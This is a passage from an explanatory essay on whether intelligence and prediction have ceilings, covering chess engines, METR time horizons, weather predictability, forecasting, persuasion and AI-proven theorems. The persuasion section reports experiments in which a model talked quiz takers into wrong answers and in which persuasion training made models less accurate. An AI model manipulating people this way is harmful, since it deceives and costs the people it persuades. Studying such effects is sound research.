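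In blitz, even the best players in the world usually lose to Leela when it starts without a knight or a rook. Playing without a rook against grandmasters from the top 50, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, second on the world list, lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. In a later challenge, Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed to win the $300 prize before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, beat Leela 20–14.

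Some of Leela's lead in blitz comes from people's lack of time. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games, a difference of about 600 points. Chollet treats speed as a machine advantage separate from intelligence. But with plenty of time and an extra knight, a person would still need to be a strong grandmaster to break even against Leela.

These games also show that perfect play doesn't necessarily earn the highest possible rating. When Leela is a rook down, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so a player that considered only the theoretical result would have no reason to prefer one move to another. Leela wins by choosing moves that people find hard to answer. Similarly, if the starting position is a draw, a player who chose at random among the moves that keep the draw would never lose, but might draw against ordinary players and get a mediocre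 rating. To get the highest rating, a player also has to exploit the mistakes that its particular opponents make.

So chess skill has a maximum, and humans are far from it. Chollet could accept this, because he doesn't equate skill with intelligence, and Leela played vastly more games to reach its level than a grandmaster plays in a lifetime.

### One ability on three scales

Whether chess ability looks bounded depends on the scale we use. A player's share of the points against a fixed opponent can't exceed 1, but dividing it by the opponent's share gives the odds, which have no maximum. A share of 0.9 becomes odds of 9, and 0.99 becomes 99. Hutter's conversion of a score I into 1/(1 − I) gives one more than the odds. The Elo gap between the players is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so it has no maximum either.

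Hutter imagined a chess program whose ability on the bounded scale equals the time, so that it plays perfectly at time 1. On the converted scale, its ability goes to infinity at that moment. He called this a mathematical singularity, but thought it probably wouldn't involve a real explosion of intelligence, since the program has only learned to play perfect chess.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that Elo ratings come from a more basic quantity, a player's strength. If one player has three times the strength of another, the odds are 3 to 1 in the stronger player's favor. Elo is the logarithm of strength, with some constants chosen to fit an older rating system. If engines gain 50 Elo points a year, their strength grows by a third each year, so progress is linear in Elo but exponential in strength. Ord notes that papers have contrasted the "linear" progress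 in chess with faster progress elsewhere, although the difference may come only from the choice of scale.

The scale also affects how close a person seems to be to the maximum. The table assumes that perfect play has a rating of 4000, the top of Regan's range, and that all the ratings belong to one pool.

| Player | Elo | Strength (beginner = 1) | Share of points against perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
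| Beginner | 1000 | 1 | 0.000003% |
| Good club player | 2000 | 316 | 0.001% |
| Carlsen | 2840 | 40,000 | 0.13% |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 9.5 million | 23% |
| Perfect player | 4000 | 32 million | 50% |

Carlsen has covered 61 percent of the distance from the beginner to perfection in Elo points, but about an eighth of one percent in strength. Saying that humans are "near the maximum" therefore means little unless one names the quantity. The last column is probably the most useful, because it gives a result that one could observe at the board. Carlsen is a very long way from perfection by that measure.

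### METR's time horizon

Chess engines can be rated by their results against opponents, but software engineering has no comparable ranking. Most AI tests report the percentage of tasks a model solves, which has a maximum of 100. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that scores stop being informative as they approach this maximum, and that there is no obvious way to compare them with scores on a harder test.

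METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this by comparing models with the time that people need. It has human experts do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. In symbols, with t for the human time, h for the horizon, and s for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer,

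chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Suppose that h is 40 hours and s is 1. The model then has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 40 hours, an 80 percent chance for a ten-hour task, and a 20 percent chance for a 160-hour task. Its chance reaches 99 percent only for tasks that take a person 24 minutes or less.

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with tasks as the opponents and human time as their strength. When s is 1, each doubling of a model's horizon is equivalent to a gain of 120 Elo points against every task.

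The best models have a horizon of roughly 40 hours. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

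### What the horizon leaves out

The horizon depends on which tasks METR chooses. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The horizon also depends on the statistical model, though sometimes less. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that capping task lengths at 8 hours would lower the 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

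Horizons for other success rates come from the same fitted curve, so METR (2026) warns that they aren't fully independent estimates. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, its midpoint and its slope. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten, which can lower its 80 percent horizon even if the model does no worse at any task.

The largest gap is in the kind of work METR measures, which is mostly tasks where success is easy to check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. The November update added tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reporting on an article in *MIT Technology Review*, described two. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical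 arguments and did worse than people.

### How a horizon could become infinite

Ord compares METR's horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. A system that makes a fatal mistake in one hour of work out of ten has an even chance of finishing a 6.6-hour task. If it fails in one hour out of a hundred, that horizon rises to 69 hours, and at one in a thousand it is 693 hours. If it never fails, the horizon is infinite. Across these four cases, reliability per hour goes from 90 percent to 99, 99.9 and 100. The last improvement is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it takes the horizon from a few months of full-time work to infinity.

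Ord sees nothing paradoxical in a perfectly reliable system, though few exist. A pocket calculator effectively has an infinite horizon for addition, but it isn't infinitely intelligent. A system with an infinite METR horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning from little data, learning on the job or having original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computation.

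Ord explains this with a distinction from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates. Like the infinity at the edge, an infinite task-length horizon can result from how we measure, while the ability itself only reaches 100 percent.

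He calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Elo and strength are similar, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so switching between them can't create or remove a bound. The horizon and reliability aren't similar, so a steep rise in horizons doesn't by itself show that ability has no limit.

A LessWrong post titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a figure equal to about 844,000 years. The discussion there compares how steeply success rates fall with task length for models and for people. If a horizon is the task length at which a model's curve drops below the human one, two almost parallel curves can cross almost anywhere, and they never cross if the model starts higher and falls no faster. That would mean the model is at least as reliable as people at the tasks in question, which is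 impressive, but the 844,000-year figure adds no further information.

The unbounded scale is still more useful to someone who wants to leave a machine working unattended, as it was for flight safety.

### When "twice as intelligent" means something

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the comparisons they support.

| Type of scale | What we can compare | Examples |
|---|---|---|
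| Ordinal | Order only | Mohs hardness, IQ |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Temperature in Celsius, Elo |
| Ratio | All of these, and how many times greater | Length, time, strength in chess |

Elo is an interval scale, like Celsius. 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Similarly, adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating would leave all the predictions the same, so a player rated 2840 isn't "twice as good" as one rated 1420. Strength does support ratios. Carlsen, at 2840, is about 3,500 times as strong as the player rated 1420, and Stockfish is about 240 times as strong as Carlsen.

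The time horizon has a true zero, so one model can have twice the horizon of another. But that doesn't make it twice as able, and equal multiples needn't even be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid doubling might only mean that models' horizons were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

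Indices that combine many tests have a similar problem. For its index, Epoch AI gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing them so that a curve like the Elo one predicts the scores. This lets us compare models that took different tests. But the predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is a convention, and a model having twice as many points as another doesn't show that it is twice as intelligent. Suppose one model has 150 points and another has 75. If we add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions don't change, but the first model now has only 43 percent more points than the second.

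An index like this can support some claims about the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined AECI, an index Anthropic uses for its models. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That ratio compares differences between scores, so moving the index's zero point doesn't change it.

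But it depends on the points being equal steps. Imagine an index that rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, a 1.9-fold acceleration. If every 10 points double some underlying strength, that strength goes from 1 to 2 in the first year and from 2 to about 7.5 in the second, so its yearly gain grows 5.5-fold. To choose between 1.9 and 5.5, we would have to know which scale is right for intelligence, and Ord doubts that there is always a right one.

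### More than one dimension

All these scales assume that AI systems can be ranked in a single order. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They imagine someone who lists every type of intellectual task, gives each a weight, measures a system on all of them and combines the results into an intelligence score of 3.56. Someone else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different number. They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a single quantity.

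Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities and failures in ways we rarely see in people. An image classifier might recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think such a mistake shows only a blind spot, much as optical illusions do in people. If intelligence were a single quantity, the mistake would show that the system was far below us.

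How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly different abilities correlate. If models that are better at one test are nearly always better at the others, most reasonable weightings will rank them in nearly the same order, and a combined index loses little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that these correlations are often weak in animals and, to some extent, in people. Newer AI models tend to improve on many tests at once, but METR's November results show that some models can do a week of programming and still can't design a useful test.

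Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures, and they would drop the idea of a ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence. Their expectation is a reasonable guess, but the lack of a single scale doesn't make superintelligence impossible. If one system is better than another at every task we compare them on, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires something close to superiority at every task.

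## Weather and world events: where prediction runs out

Weather forecasters can't see every gust and cloud, and whatever they miss can change the weather that follows. This may put the same limit on forecasts by people and machines. In chess, by contrast, players see the whole board, so only their own ability limits how well they can play. Meteorologists have argued since the 1960s about where the limit on forecasting lies, and AI has recently reopened the argument.

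### How small errors grow

In *Predictability*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1972) asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open, but explained that every computer forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and that errors in this estimate grow. He estimated that small errors in large-scale features, such as the position of a storm system, double in about three days. Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by about three days, the time the error takes to return to its original size.

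More generally, if errors double every *d* days, measurements that are *n* times better extend the forecast by

extra days = *d* × log₂(*n*)

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40. Each extra day requires a larger increase in accuracy than the last, but forecast range would have no maximum. It would be like intelligence in Altman's formula, where intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources.

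Lorenz thought that small-scale errors spoil this calculation. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less, and Lorenz argued that within a day or so they cause errors in the large-scale pattern, which then grow as if they had been there from the start. Halving the errors at cloud scale would therefore extend the forecast by only hours. He called this the less firmly established part of his argument, and concluded that it greatly reduced the hope of forecasting two weeks or more ahead.

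Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple example of how the gains can run out. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, which are about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that such a model gives good forecasts for seven days, and that errors grow twice as fast each time we halve the width of the boxes. The first halving then adds 3.5 days, the next adds 1.75, and so on. The total is

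7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Ten halvings would shrink the boxes to about 10 metres and extend the forecast to just under 14 days. All further halvings combined would add less than ten minutes.

If Lorenz was right, a machine with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of physics would face the same horizon, because it would still have to measure the air, and any error, however small, would ruin the forecast after about two weeks. After that, it could give only the odds, as the perfect predictor in Solomonoff's theory does when the environment involves chance. Palmer noted that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly imply such a horizon. The evidence for it comes mostly from simulations.

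### How firm is the two-week limit?

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. More detailed simulations have since given somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

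In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig tested the idea with ICON, a conventional model that calculates the weather from physical equations. They ran sets of five forecasts from slightly different starting points and measured how long the forecasts took to drift apart. They gradually reduced the initial differences to a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's measurements. Over the first tenfold reduction, the forecast range grew steadily, as the doubling formula predicts. After that the gains shrank, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

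That number depends on how much error one accepts. Selz and Craig stopped counting when the differences between forecasts reached a quarter of their eventual size, a threshold they call arbitrary. Someone who can use a rougher forecast has a later horizon. The horizon also depends on what is being predicted. Lorenz expected weekly average temperatures and weekly rainfall to be predictable further ahead than the weather on a given day. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, built an AI model on this principle. It predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather, and at five to six weeks it beats the leading physics-based system on several measures.

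Forecasters also have room to improve before they get near the limit. In Selz and Craig's simulations, small-scale errors dominate only when the initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of today's level. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts of regional weather. Lorenz had already blamed most forecasting errors in 1972 on gaps in observations of large-scale features and on imperfect models. So claim 1 probably holds for day-to-day weather, but claim 2 fails.

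### What AI has done for hurricane forecasts

Conventional weather models use physics to calculate how air moves. AI weather models train on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and repeat that step to forecast further. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

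Hardly anyone expected neural networks to forecast the weather so well from past data. One earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, although the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost exactly like today and see what happened next, so the limit applies mostly to that method. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and can apply what they learned about storms in one region to similar storms elsewhere. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the networks also benefit from training on data without the fastest and smallest motions, where errors grow most quickly.

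Hurricane forecasting has seen a similar surprise. One expert had written a paper suggesting that forecasts of cyclone paths might have reached their limits. Some years later, Google's researchers previewed an experimental cyclone model to him and other experts, and he told the team that its performance was potentially revolutionary, according to Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*.

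*Nature* published results for the WeatherNext model in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) states that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning. Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) says the improvement equals roughly a decade of progress in meteorology.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports an outside check of DeepMind's model during the 2026 season. A former branch chief of the US National Hurricane Center compiled the figures, which cover storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model. It also beat the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. It was only about as good as the official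 forecasts at predicting storm strength, and a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases did better than both.

Isaias formed later and was the only Atlantic storm to become a hurricane that year. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. One storm is weak evidence, and the Atlantic had only ten named storms all season. But the eastern Pacific had twenty, and this was the second year running in which the model had beaten the official track forecasts at most forecast ranges.

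The center's forecasters began using DeepMind's model in 2025, so the comparison is between the model alone and people who could consult it along with their other sources. Lowry explains that the forecasters also knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but at first its forecasts jumped around far more.

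An extra day of forecast is a small part of a two-week horizon, but it can give people time to leave the coast before the roads flood. Hutter's point that a tiny lead can matter enormously near a maximum applies here too, even without a rival.

### A month ahead, with hindsight

None of these forecasts goes beyond two weeks. Vonich and Hakim asked whether a forecast could, if it began from the right starting point. They used GraphCast, an earlier AI model from Google DeepMind, and a standard reconstruction of past weather called ERA5. Their procedure had four steps:

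1. Run a forecast from the ERA5 estimate of the atmosphere on a given day.
2. Compare it with what the weather actually did.
3. Work backwards through the neural network to find which small changes to the starting point would have reduced the error.
4. Make those changes and run the forecast again, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually more.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error on average, and the smallest reduction was 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, they repeated the work with more precise arithmetic, fitting up to 32 days of weather. A 15-day forecast was about as accurate as an ordinary 5-day one. The forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill up to day 33.

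The changes to the starting points were about as large as the usual errors in estimating them. Vonich and Hakim therefore argued that the atmosphere's large-scale behaviour may be predictable for a month or more, and that small-scale errors may affect it less than Lorenz thought.

But they had to know how the weather turned out to find the right starting point, which nobody can know for next month, and they said they had shown only that such starting points exist. Fitting a forecast to a known outcome can also correct for mistakes in the model rather than in the measurements. To check, they gave the adjusted starting points to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Four days into the forecast, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 percent. Part of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the adjusted information,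 but much of the gain was evidently specific to GraphCast.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, makes the month-long result less convincing. They kept the starting point fixed and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced its error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the starting point. A good fit therefore can't show whether the starting point or the model was wrong.

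They then adjusted both together, but kept a change to the starting point only if it improved both models' forecasts. The table shows how much the adjusted starting points alone reduced errors in one standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern.

| Rule for changing the starting point | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Must improve GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Must improve both models | 31% | 21% |

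The second row is probably a better guide to what improved measurements could achieve, though the two models may share some errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reflects a longer natural limit, because the adjustments may be overfitted, meaning that they match one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything general.

### Can a model without butterflies find the limit?

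Selz and Craig doubt that AI models can be used to answer the question. They tested six, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, shrinking the initial errors kept extending the forecast with no sign of a limit. Others appeared to have a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which in two models disappeared when the researchers switched to a different kind of processor. If a model leaves out the process that is supposed to limit prediction, its long forecasts can't show that no limit exists.

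Vonich and Hakim reasonably reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which contains small-scale disturbances. If small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, it is hard to see how any starting point could lead GraphCast to follow real weather for a month. Overfitting is one possible explanation, and their follow-up makes it more plausible.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found out why the effect is missing. They used a simple mathematical system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. They trained the same kind of neural network on different amounts of detail. The network trained on complete data reproduced the explosive growth of small errors. When the network was trained on only the slow variables, at wider time intervals, the butterfly effect disappeared, and its forecasts of those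 variables were about seven times more accurate.

They saw the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, but its small errors grew much more like those in a physical model. Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth. Such a model can forecast better because it is less faithful to the physics, but it may do worse where the missing physics matters. AI models do have trouble with extremes that have no precedent in their training data.

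Day-to-day weather forecasting still seems likely to have a finite horizon, but where it lies is less certain than "two weeks" suggests. In 1972, Lorenz said a method that generally produces good daily forecasts at that range would settle the matter. Vonich and Hakim's hindcasts don't qualify, because a forecaster would have to find the starting point before the weather happened.

### Elections, wars and other events

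No equations describe elections the way they describe the atmosphere, so estimates of how predictable human affairs are rest on much weaker evidence. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of ability can remove. They argued that people are already close to that limit in forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either task, especially forecasters who work in teams with simple software.

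This is claim 2 applied to two fields. To test it for forecasting, we need a way to score probabilities. The usual one is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event really has a 70 percent chance, the best possible forecast is 70 percent, and its average score is

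0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

No forecaster can do better on such events without learning something new about them. This 0.21 is the irreducible error.

In ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute tests people and language models on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported scores adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament that summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth, although luck plays a large part in any single tournament.

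The best human forecasters were still ahead in 2025, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But GPT-4.5 dates from early that year, and much stronger models have appeared since. A human lead over one machine also doesn't show that people are near the limit. A child's lead over language models in learning words didn't show that either. The superforecasters scored 0.081, so the irreducible error on those questions is at most about 0.081, but it could be 0.08 or 0.03.

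The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. After the polls close in an election, the result is fixed, and forecasters are uncertain only because nobody has counted the votes. A machine that read every local newspaper and opinion poll might face a lower irreducible error than a person who reads a few. Lorenz's argument gives a reason to expect that better information will eventually stop improving weather forecasts. Nobody has an equally good argument for politics, though some political events probably do depend on accidents that no one could foresee.

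### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim less well. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,200 people take part in an online quiz. Quiz takers chatted while answering with a persuader who tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude succeeded more often in both directions, and when it argued for wrong answers, it lowered the quiz takers' accuracy and earnings.

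Those quiz takers did act against their own interests, but only because they believed the wrong answer was right, and little money was at stake. The human persuaders weren't professionals either. The result shows that a 2024 model could out-argue motivated ordinary people in a short chat, but not that a machine could talk someone into giving away their savings more easily than an experienced fraudster could.

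*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), describes a much larger experiment that tested whether persuasive ability had stopped improving. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training in persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models' statements less accurate. The experiment measured changes in opinion rather than behaviour, so it tests only part of the claim. But gains of that size make it unlikely that the models had been close to a ceiling.

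### What a small improvement is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction for forecasting also depends on what "meaningfully" means. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 60 percent will have an average Brier score of 0.22, almost the same as the 0.21 for one who says 70 percent. But if the first forecaster sells contracts for 60 cents each that pay a dollar when the event happens, a buyer who knows the true chance will make an average of 10 cents per contract, a 17 percent return, and can do it again with the next event.

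The same arithmetic applies to the superforecasters. The gap between a forecaster's average score and the irreducible error equals the average squared difference between the forecasts and the true chances. If the irreducible error on the ForecastBench questions were 0.071, the superforecasters' average score would be within 0.01 of the best possible, but their probabilities would typically be off by about ten percentage points. A government deciding whether to prepare for a war, or an insurer pricing coverage against one, would pay a great deal to remove an error of that size.

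## Mathematics in 2026: results that needed no new data

Proving a theorem requires no new data, unlike forecasting, where some of the relevant information hasn't been measured or doesn't exist yet. The axioms behind most of modern mathematics fit on a page, and every theorem follows from them by steps that a computer can check. How much a person or a machine can prove therefore depends on how much computation they can do and how well they choose what to try, and isn't restricted by a limit on learning from data, such as Chollet's optimality bound.

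### Limits on data and limits on computation

Tao (2026) gives the 10^10^10th digit of pi as an example of a question that anyone can ask but that isn't worth much attention. 10^10^10 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The definition of pi determines the digit, and a program a few lines long would eventually print it. But every known method takes far more steps than the observable universe has atoms, and no new observation would help.

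Solomonoff induction hides this difficulty by assuming unlimited computation. Suppose we list every mathematical statement, shortest first, and write a 1 next to each one that has a proof of up to a million pages and a 0 next to the rest. A short program can produce these digits by checking every possible text of that length. If the program is 10,000 bits long, then for a predictor with unlimited computation the whole infinite list contains only about as much information as half a page of text. Solomonoff's method therefore makes at most 10,000 mistakes on the list, whether the proofs take one line or half a million pages.

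A prover with limited computation can need vastly more time if it doesn't know the right method. In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, until one of them finds a proof. If the best program for the job is 1,000 bits long, the search may take about 2^1000 (roughly 10^301) times as long as that program. By comparison, a predictor that doesn't know the right 1,000-bit program makes at most 1,000 mistakes as a result.

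Good judgement can replace a lot of computation. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten things to try at each. A blind search has 10^20 combinations to go through. Someone who can rule out half of the options at every step has only 5^20, about a million times fewer, so this modest improvement in judgement helps as much as a computer a million times faster.

Chollet's formula misses all of this. It measures information by the length of the shortest program, and a very short program can find a proof of any provable statement from the axioms by trying every possible proof in turn. By this measure, anyone who knows the axioms already has nearly the whole solution. Priors are close to 1 and generalization difficulty is close to 0, so the ratio is close to 0 for both Tao and a first-year student, and we need to measure compute efficiency to tell them apart.

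Compute efficiency has a maximum as well, at least for a fixed list of problems on a given machine, because some program solves them in the fewest steps. But however good a prover is, some theorems will be too hard for it, because no formula can tell us how long the shortest proof of a statement could be. If we had such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every text up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this.

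### Thirty-two problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had recently fallen. During a wave of AI results, mathematicians and machines resolved 32 of them in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

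The ranking measures attention, so a problem high on the list may be more fashionable than deep. But attention also means that many people have tried these problems, so the easy ones should already be solved. AI companies tend to choose famous problems because solving one makes news, so we can't assume that AI would resolve a third of all open problems. The count also can't go above 100. Tao thinks that good open problems are becoming scarce, even though anyone can make up new ones.

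Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Still, some of the best-known AI results are counterexamples, which a fast machine can look for by testing a great many candidates. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in geometry, which dated from 1946, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, with another counterexample, and that others had verified the result by the next morning.

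On October 6, OpenAI published the largest single release, 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and 27 percent as solved in special cases. Counterexamples again made up 21 percent. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

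### Five pages on invariant subspaces

On December 2, Anthropic published a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov (2026) in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

The problem concerns operators, which are rules that send each point of a space to a point in the same space. Spinning a globe, for example, moves almost every point, but it takes no point off the line through the poles or out of the plane of the equator. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace.

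A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space, but it can have infinitely many dimensions. Each point is then an infinite list of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. One operator moves every number one place along and puts a 0 in front, so (5, 3, 1, …) becomes (0, 5, 3, 1, …). Lists that start with 0 still start with 0 afterwards, so they form an invariant subspace. An operator is bounded if it never stretches anything by more than some fixed factor. The question was whether every bounded operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

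The subspace also has to be closed, meaning that if a sequence of its points approaches a limit, that limit is in the subspace too. Without this condition, it is easy to prove that the answer is yes.

In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no invariant subspace in certain Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. The question remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Claude proved the opposite by constructing an operator that has none.

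If we start at any point except zero and apply such an operator again and again, combinations of the resulting points must come as close as we like to every point in the space. If this failed for even one starting point, the points that the combinations do approach would form an invariant subspace. Claude's operator consists of small blocks that shift numbers along, stacked and linked so that no closed subspace is invariant except zero and the whole space.

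Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The release also included a 3,753-line version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the proof from its source files passed three separate checking programs. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not the easier case of Banach spaces. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof no longer went through. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a walkthrough for human readers.

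### How much computing and how much help?

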